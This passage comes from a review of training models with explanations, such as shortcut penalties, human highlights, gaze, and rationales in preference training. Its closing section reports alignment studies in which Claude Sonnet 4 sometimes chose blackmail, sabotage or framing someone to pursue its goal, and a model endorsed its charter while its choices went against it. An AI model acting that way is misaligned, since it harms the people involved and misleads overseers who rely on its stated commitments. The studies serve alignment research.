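| Message hidden in the pixel values of skin photographs | No | 34.9 | 42.8 | 57.0 |
| Timestamp on everyday photographs | Yes | 43.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 |
| Collar in portraits, when predicting hair colour | Yes | 82.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 |

A direction can therefore express cues that no mask can, such as extra brightness. A mask for brightness has to cover the whole picture, so the penalty discourages the network from using any of it. With the direction penalty, accuracy on brightened X-rays came within about a point of the 78.8% that the ordinary network scored on clean ones. This result is the most relevant to colour casts, which also cover the whole picture.

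The hidden message was harder to remove. Accuracy on affected skin photographs was still 17 points lower than on clean ones. People can hardly see the message, so they couldn't sort images by whether they contain it. The researchers had inserted it themselves. Dreyer and colleagues suggest using explanation tools to find affected images semi-automatically.

A direction penalty can apply to just one class. In the timestamp experiment, the timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but related features are real evidence for "digital clock". Penalizing only the score for "tench" did not reduce accuracy on clocks and similar classes, but removing the direction for every class did. The direction penalty added about 20% to VGG-16's training time, compared with 73% for the mask penalty.

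The main difficulty is finding the direction in which the cue moves the activations. Common methods look for the boundary that best separates images with the cue from images without it, but the direction across that boundary can be different. In the controlled VGG-16 experiments, the formula above gave an alignment of over 90% with the true direction, while the alternatives stayed below 60%.

The cue's direction may also overlap with useful features. For EfficientNet, another network, the penalty lowered accuracy on clean skin photographs from 84.2% to 78.7%. The penalty also measures the network's sensitivity only at the training examples, as other gradient penalties do.

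### Medical scans, irises and faces

Recent medical studies more often measure whether heat maps fall inside radiologists' boxes than whether networks have stopped using a known shortcut. Faruqui and Dubey (*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, 2026) trained 224 models to detect seven conditions in chest X-rays, varying the explanation loss and its weight. As the weight rose from 0.25 to 1, a larger share of the heat map fell inside the boxes. Median accuracy stayed about the same, but average accuracy drifted down and results varied more, so the higher weight hurt some of the models.

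*Learning from the Right Regions* extends this approach to 14 conditions that can occur together, comparing each condition's heat map only with that condition's boxes. The table compares training without guidance to training with the largest weight. The F1 scores pool the decisions for all conditions.

| Network | Share of heat map inside boxes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
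| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

Localization improved greatly in all four networks. Classification barely changed in one, improved somewhat in two and got worse in ViT-B/32, where a higher share of positive predictions were wrong. Each configuration was trained only once, so some of the differences in F1 may be due to chance. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so relying on a shortcut common to both would not lower a network's score.

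Biometric tests are more demanding because the fakes in the test data can differ from those in training. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks to detect fake irises, such as printed photographs and patterned contact lenses, leaving one type of fake out of training each time. They also trained networks to detect synthetic faces and tested them mostly on faces from generators not used in training. For comparison, they used chest X-rays, where the training and test data were alike.

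The baseline already matched the heat map for the correct class to a human one, and the new methods also used the heat map for the wrong class. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs.

| Guidance | Chest X-rays | Irises | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class's map matches the human map | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Difference between the two maps matches the human map | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
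| Wrong class's map also matches the inverted human map | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Wrong class's map matches the inverse of the correct class's map | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

Two of the new methods gave a clear gain on faces, but none helped on X-rays. The best result on irises was 0.004 above the baseline, far less than the reported spread of about 0.09. Every row uses human heat maps, so the table can't show how much they helped compared with training on labels alone.

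Piland and colleagues also trained networks on a deliberately false human map that marked the edges of every picture. Most of the networks' heat maps for the correct class highlighted the edges, though the networks could still classify the images. Subtracting the wrong class's heat map from the correct class's often revealed the actual subject, such as the chest in an X-ray or the area around the eyes in a face.

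## How reliable human explanations are as targets

Training can shift a network's heat maps towards a false target, as Piland and colleagues found with their edge maps. Explanation supervision therefore depends on people identifying the right evidence, whether they highlight single examples or write general lists. Different people may choose different evidence, and the evidence a person relies on may not help a model.

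### How far annotators agree

Zaidan and colleagues measured agreement on 100 of the film reviews from their timing study. They counted a phrase as shared if another annotator had highlighted at least one word of it. They compared each pair of annotators only on reviews where the two agreed on the verdict. Each row of the table gives the percentage of one annotator's phrases that the others also highlighted.

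| Annotator | Phrases per review | Student 1 | Student 2 | Author 1 | Author 2 | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 5.02 | – | 69.6 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 91.4 |
| Student 2 | 10.14 | 42.3 | – | 50.2 | 67.8 | 80.9 |
| Author 1 | 6.52 | 49.0 | 68.0 | – | 79.9 | 90.9 |
| Author 2 | 11.36 | 39.7 | 56.2 | 49.3 | – | 75.5 |

Even by this lenient standard, only about 60% of one annotator's phrases overlapped with another's on average. Any two annotators gave the same verdict on at least 92% of reviews, so they agreed much more about the verdict than about the reasons for it.

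Much of the difference comes from how thoroughly each person annotated. The second author marked more than twice as many phrases as the first student, including 80% of the student's phrases, while the student marked 40% of the author's. The guidelines allowed for this, since annotators had to mark enough phrases to make a convincing case and could skim the plot summary. If the first student's highlights were the target, an attribution penalty would lower the scores of about 60% of the phrases that the second author considered reasons.

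More seriously, the first author marked four phrases as reasons for a positive verdict that the second author partly highlighted as reasons for a negative one. One was the sentence about a film's "numerous flaws". Another compared *Beloved* to "an incredibly difficult chamber drama paired with a ghost story", which could attract one viewer and put off another. The second author had the verdict wrong in these cases, so a wrong label can lead to wrong highlights. Such conflicts were rare, affecting four of the roughly 300 phrases the first author marked in that part of the study.

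### Workers and instructions

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested how much highlights depend on the way researchers collect them. They had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers annotate each of 100 short film reviews and 100 common-sense questions. The workers saw the right answer and had to mark at least one word that supported it.

The site records how often past employers approved each worker's submissions. Among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of responses to the questions had no marked words. Among those with rates above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%, but some of the remaining work was still careless, such as marking only the first word of every text. Some workers with the site's "Master" qualification also did consistently poor work. Chiang and Lee eventually picked reliable workers by hand.

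They then gave these workers seven versions of the instructions. Four were vague, asking for words or parts that "support" the answer or are "critical" for predicting it. Two added sample annotations, one set with short marks and one with long marks. The last defined the words to mark as those whose removal would make the worker less confident of the answer. The table shows the percentage of words that workers marked and the percentage of marked words that were stop words such as "the" and "is".

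| Instructions | Reviews, words marked | Reviews, stop words | Questions, words marked | Questions, stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four vague versions | 29–38 | 17–27 | 30–43 | 17–24 |
| Samples with short marks | 36 | 24 | 33 | 16 |
| Samples with long marks | 45 | 28 | 38 | 24 |
| Definition by removal | 21 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

In a 20-word review, workers would mark about four words with the definition and about nine with the long samples. On the reviews, workers agreed with each other most when they had the definition, and samples did not improve agreement. This pattern mostly disappeared on the questions, where agreement was higher overall. Chiang and Lee suggest that people share common sense more than tastes in films.

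The instructions also affected which attribution method looked most plausible. Chiang and Lee compared BERT's attributions for the reviews with the human marks using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Integrated gradients scored higher than plain gradients against marks from the removal definition (0.47 versus 0.42), but lower against marks from the long samples (0.34 versus 0.41).

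They didn't train models on the marks, so it is unclear which instructions produce the best targets. The removal definition at least matches contrast examples, which are also made by deleting the marked words. Researchers often can't tell which definition their annotators had in mind. Chiang and Lee examined seven datasets in ERASER, a widely used collection of texts with rationales, and found none that documented both the workers' qualifications and the detailed instructions.

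### Learning each annotator's habits

Researchers usually handle disagreement by taking a majority vote over the marks. *MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents an alternative for medical scans outlined by several radiologists. Some outlines are missing, and the files often don't record who drew which one.

During training, their method learns a short list of numbers for each annotator that represents habits such as drawing generous outlines. To fill in a missing mask, a generator network combines the annotator's numbers with features of the scan and the merged mask, and produces the mask that the annotator would probably have drawn.

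The method infers who drew each real mask by pairing the real masks with the generated ones so that the total difference in pixels is as small as possible. Suppose a scan has two real masks of 30 and 50 pixels, and the generated masks are 32 pixels for a cautious annotator and 48 for a generous one. If each smaller mask lies inside the larger ones, pairing 30 with 32 and 50 with 48 gives a total difference of 4 pixels, and the opposite pairing gives 36. The method therefore attributes the 30-pixel mask to the cautious annotator and the 50-pixel mask to the generous one.

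The explanation loss then compares the classifier's Grad-CAM heat map $a$ with every annotator's generated mask $\hat E_u$:

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_u w_u \lVert \hat E_u - a \rVert_1$$

The weights $w_u$ add up to 1, and training adjusts them so that noisy annotators count less. However, training chooses the weights that lower the loss, so it favours the annotator whose masks are closest to the model's current heat maps, even if another annotator is more accurate. For example, if the heat map differs from one annotator's masks by 0.2 and from another's by 0.4, equal weights give a loss of 0.3, while putting all the weight on the first annotator gives 0.2.

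The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on 100 lung scans or 40 pancreas scans.

| Training | Lung nodules | Pancreatic tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 66.4 | 85.1 |
| One mask per scan, chosen at random | 66.8 | 86.4 |
| Average loss over all masks | 67.1 | 88.9 |
| Majority mask | 67.4 | 88.8 |
| Learned annotators (MAGI) | 69.0 | 90.0 |

By modelling the annotators, Zhang and colleagues improved on the best simple method by 1.6 points on the lungs and 1.2 on the pancreas. They imitated varied annotators by adding random noise along the edges of the outlines, so their results mainly concern disagreement about where an edge runs. Merging or reweighting marks won't settle a disagreement between two people who cite the same sentence for opposite verdicts, because they disagree about what the sentence means.

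### Human gaze as a target and as a hint

People might also reveal which parts of an input they use without marking anything. Zaidan and colleagues suggested in 2007 that eye tracking could collect rationales passively. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues tried a version of this with images in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026). They recorded the eye movements of 58 people over 7,109 trials, in which the participants read charts, counted objects or searched detailed pictures for a target. Each recording gives a list of fixations, the points where the eyes paused.

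A large vision-language model received the picture, the question and the fixations, but not the right answer. It wrote out its reasoning, citing a point in the picture at each step, and the researchers discarded any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to produce the remaining reasoning from the picture and question alone. In Hase and Bansal's terms, the explanation is an extra target that the model must predict.

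Sarch and colleagues varied how closely the reasoning had to follow the fixations:

- In the strict version, it had to include a step for every fixation.
- In the selective version, it could skip fixations but couldn't cite any other point.
- In the flexible version, the fixations were only a hint, and it could ignore them or cite other points.

A shuffled control used the strict version with fixations from a different trial, and another control used no gaze data. A raw version trained directly on the fixations combined with what the participants had said aloud, without using the large model.

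The table gives average accuracy on six public tests. It also gives a gaze score, which measures how well the points the model cites predict where people looked. A score of 0 is no better than a uniform guess, and each additional bit doubles the average likelihood. Using half of a person's fixations to predict the other half gives a score of 1.97. The last two columns show results after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers and used no gaze data.

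| Use of gaze | Accuracy (%) | Gaze score (bits) | Accuracy after reinforcement (%) | Gaze score after reinforcement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 55.5 | 0.46 | – | – |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Flexible | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |
| Selective | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Strict | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Strict, shuffled | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
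| Raw gaze and speech | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |

The shuffled control keeps the strict format, including requiring a step at every point, and removes only the link between the fixations and the picture. Accuracy hardly changed, but the gaze score fell from 1.04 to almost zero. So in the strict version, where people looked affected where the model pointed but had little effect on how often it was right.

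Requiring the reasoning to explain every fixation lowered accuracy. The strict and selective versions used the same three-stage procedure for writing the reasoning, but the selective version could skip fixations, and its accuracy was 6.9 points higher. People look back at things they have already seen, partly because their memory is limited, and a model that imitates every fixation learns to do the same. The strict model re-examined earlier observations much more often than the original model did, and it sometimes got stuck in loops.

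The best comparison for the flexible version is the no-gaze version, because both used the same simpler procedure. Gaze added 1.1 points, mostly from visual search, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%. When Sarch and colleagues shuffled the fixations in the flexible version, accuracy fell to 63.4%, slightly below the model without gaze. The content of the gaze therefore seems to have helped a little as a hint. Reinforcement learning then removed the advantage in accuracy.

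The lasting benefit was in the explanations. After reinforcement learning, 74.9% of the flexible model's sampled claims were true of the picture and pointed to about the right place, compared with 70.5% for the model trained without gaze. Another language model judged the claims, and two people who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with it about 85% of the time.

The study also tested which parts of the flexible supervision were useful. Training on the coordinates without the written reasoning gave 58.6%, and training on the reasoning without the coordinates gave 61.9%, both well below the 65.3% from training on the two together.

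### Explanations that come from models

The no-gaze version, which used only model-written explanations, accounts for 8.7 of the 9.8 points gained by the flexible version, although the smaller model may have learned more from the larger one's reasoning than where to look. Yessenalina and colleagues' automatic highlights had also matched human ones on film reviews. So the explanations may not need to come from people, at least when another model can already identify what matters.

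*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to imitation learning, in which a network learns to drive a car or move a robot arm by copying an expert. A vision-language model summarizes the task from sample frames of each demonstration and lists the objects that might appear. A detector finds those objects in every frame, and the vision-language model picks the ones that matter for the expert's action, such as a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement. The program draws a soft-edged spot around each chosen object, and the loss penalizes the network's activity outside these spots.

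| Training | Driving score, familiar routes | Driving score, new routes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.8 | 12.2 |
| Masks from the current frame | 49.8 | 16.0 |
| Masks that also include recent frames | 62.4 | 30.2 |

The full method also beat all six methods that used recorded human gaze, scoring about two points higher than the best of them on each set of routes. That lead is smaller than the standard errors of the full method's scores (3.9 and 2.8 points), so the comparison is closer to a tie. The results also depended heavily on how the program drew the masks. When it used only the current frame, the method did far worse than the best gaze method.

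On a real robot arm, the masks raised the number of successes from 8 to 28 out of 40 attempts. In the half of these attempts made among distracting objects, imitation alone succeeded in 1 of 20 and the guided network in 13 of 20. The robot experiment included no comparison with human gaze, and neither experiment included masks drawn by people.

In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the masks with a small "masker" network, trained alongside the classifier, rather than an outside model. In their method, ALIGN, the masker learns to pick out a compact region that makes the classifier confident of the right label when given only that region, and not confident when given only the rest. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9 from the region and 0.3 from the rest, the difference is 0.6, and training pushes that difference towards 1. The classifier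 also learns to match its Grad-CAM heat maps to the masks.

Across eight sets of photographs, accuracy averaged 82.8% without explanation guidance and 84.2% with the learned masks, which improved accuracy on six sets and lowered it on the other two. On photographs from sources not used in training, the average rose from 64.6% for an ordinary classifier to 65.9%, but in one case accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

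In the same experiment, Hong and colleagues also tried masks from the Segment Anything Model, which divides pictures into regions without using any information about the task. They conclude that these masks helped too, but accuracy fell on six of the eight sets and averaged 82.1%. Masks made from the brightness of each pixel gave 82.4%, so masks with no connection to the task did about as well as those from a powerful segmentation model. Similarly, random image regions had matched human ones in visual question answering.

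Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, used a classifier's own attributions as targets. They first trained an ordinary classifier and used a method called SHAP to map which parts of each training image supported the correct class. They then trained a second branch to predict these maps, and a new final layer combined the features from both branches. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of network and dataset, by 0.24 to 4.72 points. However, the second branch was nearly a full copy of the network, and the baseline classifier had no such branch. The extra capacity could therefore explain some or all of the gain, and there was no test with random maps to rule this out.

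Neither ALIGN nor IMPACTX was compared with human masks, and both have a weakness that human masks don't share, because their targets come from a classifier trained on the same labels. If every crested auklet in the training photographs has a blue square on it, the square makes the classifier confident, so a compact mask over the square meets the objective of ALIGN's masker. The attributions of a classifier that relies on the square would also highlight it. Gong and colleagues' masks come from a model with outside knowledge, which can recognize that a pedestrian, unlike an unrelated symbol, matters to a driver. When they added symbols to the driving images that revealed the expert's actions, their method still had the highest average score.

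### What happens to the cost advantage of lists

Machine-made masks remove much of the time advantage of class-level explanations. In the earlier time budget, a word list took 32 minutes, and highlighting 1,000 reviews took between 2.4 and 31 hours. If a model makes the highlights, people only need to check them. If each check takes 3.2 seconds, as judging a word did for DUALIST users, checking all 1,000 would take 53 minutes, and checking a sample of 100 would take about five. Computing time can still be a constraint. Gong and colleagues avoided running the vision-language model on every frame because it would have required too much computation.

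The errors, though, resemble those of a list, because a single model can repeat one mistake throughout the data. Gong and colleagues' object detector couldn't detect the robot's gripper, so they had to train a separate one for it. Their vision-language model also rates importance only when the set of visible objects changes. If a pedestrian who is already in view steps onto the crossing, the masks may still leave that person out.

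A quick check would reveal a missing gripper, but rarer errors are easier to overlook. If a mistake affects 1% of the masks, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of not including it. Once someone notices the mistake, a single change to the model's instructions might correct every mask. Such an instruction is itself a class-level explanation, which the model applies to each example.

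## Comments on single answers and general rules in training from human feedback

Developers who train language models on human judgements of quality can also collect explanations of single examples or general rules. In preference training, a person compares two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Either way, one choice between two long answers gives little information about why one is better. The person can add a comment on those two answers, or state once what makes any answer good.

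### Marking the faults in an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowdworkers to mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. They trained a separate reward model to detect each kind. The model for factual errors gives each sentence +1 if it seems accurate and −1 if it doesn't. If only the second of three sentences is false, the rewards are +1, −1 and +1, so training can discourage that sentence and still encourage the other two. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score after the last word.

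For comparison, the same workers ranked four answers to each question. Each task took about six minutes per question. The table shows how the reward models for each kind of error scored the resulting answers.

| Training | Parts of sentences without irrelevant text | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Rankings | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
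| Marked errors | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores favour the model in the last row, because it was trained to satisfy the same reward models. Human judges also rated its answers more complete than the ranking-trained model's in 39 of 200 cases and less complete in 19. On overall quality, they preferred its answers in 61 cases and the ranking-trained model's in 49, with the rest tied, a gap that chance could easily produce.

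Another of their experiments shows more cleanly the value of locating the problem within a text. An existing program scored the toxicity of generated text, either once at the end or after every sentence. In the second case, the reward for each sentence was the score before it minus the score after it. If the score goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 over three sentences, the rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1. They add up to −0.6, the negative of the final score, so they rank whole texts in the same order as a single reward at the end, but they also show that the second sentence caused the problem. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards.

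The feedback on factual answers combines the two levels of explanation. Workers located the errors in each answer, but the researchers chose the three kinds of error and their weights once for the whole task. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by about a third and lowered the share of sentences without factual errors from 86% to 76%.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked in 277 of a language model's answers and gave reasons. Marking passages added only 9% to annotation time. The model then rewrote its answers one marked passage at a time, and each version became the preferred answer in a pair with the version before it. Judges' ratings put the model trained on these pairs 169 Elo points above one trained on ordinary comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time.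 Most of that advantage remained when both used 277 pairs. No model in the study revised its answers without human marks, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the marks and how much from the rewriting.

Annotators in that study agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. Wu and colleagues' workers agreed more on errors than on preferences when the researchers ignored the marks' exact boundaries. The difference may come from the instructions, since Wu and colleagues defined three kinds of error, while the other annotators chose from 39 attributes and didn't have to mark everything.

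### Written reasons for a preference

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a written reason to each preference pair. A language model wrote the reasons, so the results concern the use of reasons more than their human origin. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} - \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x, A \succ B)$$

Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary preference loss, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the reason $r$, given the prompt $x$ and that answer $A$ beat answer $B$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the reasons count. In Hase and Bansal's terms, the reason is an extra target.

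On one dataset, ordinary preference training needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a 60% win rate against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training with reasons needed only 3,000 pairs to reach that rate, and eventually passed 66%. It also produced answers less than a fifth as long on average. A model trained on shuffled reasons won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the original reasons. This mainly shows that irrelevant reasons do harm, since they train a model to write text unrelated to the prompt.

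Just and colleagues also compared general reasons, which cited qualities such as clarity and conciseness, with detailed reasons about the particular answers. The model learned faster from the general reasons, perhaps because the same qualities recur across many pairs. Their theory is consistent with this, because its upper bound on the error rises as a reason includes more information unrelated to the preference. This is close to a comparison of class-level and instance-level explanations, but each general reason accompanied a single pair. Nobody tested whether one statement for all the pairs, such as "prefer clear and concise answers", would have worked as well.

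In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared 350 pairs of robot paths and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the ticks. A control replaced the reasons with a penalty that keeps rewards small and smooth from one moment to the next. The table gives results for the higher of two weights on the learned reward.

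| Reward model trained on | Robot reached the goal safely | Annotators preferred its path |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothness penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped, but the penalty helped more and needed no extra annotation. Similarly, in visual question answering, a loss that used no marks had matched HINT and SCR. At the lower weight, the penalty alone also did slightly better than reasons alone, but combining them gave the highest success rate, 78.3%.

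A written reason such as "this answer is more direct" doesn't give each word a target score, as a highlight does, so training can only teach the model to predict the sentence or to tick the corresponding box. The model may learn to produce good reasons without using them to choose, which is again the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. Marked passages are closer to highlights, but Wu and colleagues used them as labels for the reward models to predict rather than as targets for attributions, so their method doesn't depend on choosing a reliable attribution method.

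### Preferences about features

People can also state which features they prefer. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, studied this with a game about choosing mushrooms. Each mushroom has six features, such as colour, weight and smell, with three possible values each. The reward for a mushroom $a$ is a weighted sum:

$$R(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{6} \theta_j R_j(a_j)$$

The score $R_j(a_j)$ depends only on the value of feature $j$, and $\theta_j$ is that feature's weight. A choice between two whole mushrooms shows only that one has a larger weighted sum of scores, which many sets of scores could explain. If the person says they prefer green to brown, the colour score must be higher for green. As long as colour has a positive weight, this settles every comparison between a green mushroom and a brown one that are otherwise the same. The other five features can take $3^5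 = 243$ combinations, so one statement settles 243 comparisons. The statement therefore works as a class-level explanation even if the person was looking at two particular mushrooms.

Peng and colleagues also used the features that people left out of their explanations. If someone says they chose by colour, the program treats the other features as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps the values of one or more of them between the two mushrooms and keeps the same preference. When the mushrooms differ in all six features, this creates $2^5 - 1 = 31$ extra comparisons. Under the stronger assumption that the other features never matter, they could take any values in either mushroom, giving $3^5 \times 3^5 = 59{,}049$ comparisons. Peng and colleagues made the weaker assumption, that the features were irrelevant in this context.

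Even the cautious version can be wrong. Suppose being green is worth 2 points, and being heavy and smelling pleasant are worth 1.5 points each. A green mushroom with both qualities beats a brown one with neither by 5 points to 0, and the person mentions only colour. After the colours are swapped, the brown mushroom should win by 3 points to 2, but the program still records a preference for the green one.

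In simulations and with real users, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a method that used only whole-mushroom choices, especially when only one feature mattered. The 36 participants worked from scoring rules that the researchers gave them, so the study didn't test how well people can explain their own tastes. Participants who answered questions about every feature took longer and found the task harder than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who also described the important features in words showed no significant increase in either time or difficulty. This is odd because they had more to do, and it may reflect differences between the groups, which had 12 people each.

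The method also needs rewards that divide into separate features, but someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size or bounciness in general. Swapping features is also harder in language, since a program can't exchange the toxicity of two answers as easily as the colours of two mushrooms.

### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmful answers with 16 written principles. In the first stage, a language model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and the researchers trained the reward model on its choices. The model made 182,831 comparisons using the 16 principles, an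 average of about 11,400 per principle. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. Part of the difference may come from a change of instructions. The people who made the original labels tended to reward evasive answers, while the later judges were told to prefer answers that explained their objections.

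Using more principles made the rewritten answers more varied but didn't improve their harmlessness scores. Too much training led the model to add stock reassurances to most of its replies to harmful requests. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

A program can apply a word list by searching for the words, but a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" needs interpretation every time. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) defines two measures of how well a principle accounts for human preferences. Coverage is the share of comparisons to which a model judges the principle relevant, and accuracy is the share of those on which its verdict matches the human one. If the model judges a principle relevant to 600 of 1,000 comparisons and matches the human verdict in 420 of them, coverage is 60% and accuracy is 70%. The 180 mismatches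 could come from a bad principle or from a model that misapplied a good one.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can improve how models interpret principles. The models learn to draft an answer, check it against a changing set of principles, and revise it if necessary. The researchers tested five models on principles that weren't in the training data. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, another language model preferred the trained models' answers to those of untrained models given the same principles as instructions. When the untrained models were also told to criticize and revise their drafts, it still preferred the trained models' answers in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. Both groups had the same principles, so the gain came from applying them better.

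People's reasons for individual judgements can also yield general principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared principles grounded in such reasons with principles from another method. When participants rated the principles one at a time, the ratings of the two sets did not differ significantly on six of seven measures.

### Rules, reasons and examples

None of these studies compares comments on single answers with general rules for the same amount of human work. Marking the roughly 2,800 questions behind Wu and colleagues' reward models would take about 280 hours at six minutes each. Bai and colleagues describe their principles as fairly ad hoc and don't report how long they took to write. The closest comparisons come from experiments in which language models wrote the training data, so the work is measured in tokens instead of hours.

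In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding reasons to examples of good behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to pursue its assigned goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good choices in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good choices with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
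| More good choices with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasoning made much more difference than the good choices alone, although both kinds of data showed the model refusing to do harm. The advice data worked with far fewer tokens, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. To prepare this data, a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, harmful choices rose to 19%. The data therefore contains reasons for single cases that a model derived from general statements, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the general statements.

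Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, varied the general statements instead. They trained models first on documents explaining a set of principles and then on example conversations. In a simple test, the examples expressed preferences for certain cheeses. Some models had read documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and others had read documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. After training on the same examples, the first group preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions. A general reason can thus determine what a model learns from examples that fit several explanations.

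Li and colleagues also compared five rules alone with the same rules plus either reasons or more detailed subrules. They used equal amounts of training data and matched the length of the two expanded versions. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. The table shows how often models justified a harmful action by misreading their rules.

| Written principles | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
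| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) follows the approach in the last row by explaining its reasoning so that the model can work out the rules itself.

Examples can easily override general statements, however. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to assign ships to trade routes. The models learned from 190 million tokens of documents describing a charter of seven rules, then from 8,192 examples of choices that the charter permitted and that were also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, a model trained this way followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first reduced this to 13%. Those 164 were the only examples that favoured one motive over the other.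 The model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so its statements were a poor guide to its choices.

In a further test, the examples demonstrated five of the seven rules, which models learned fully with or without the documents. For the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues removed demonstrations of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up to Li and colleagues' work using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also found examples effective, reporting that training on chats instilled traits that carried over to unfamiliar situations.
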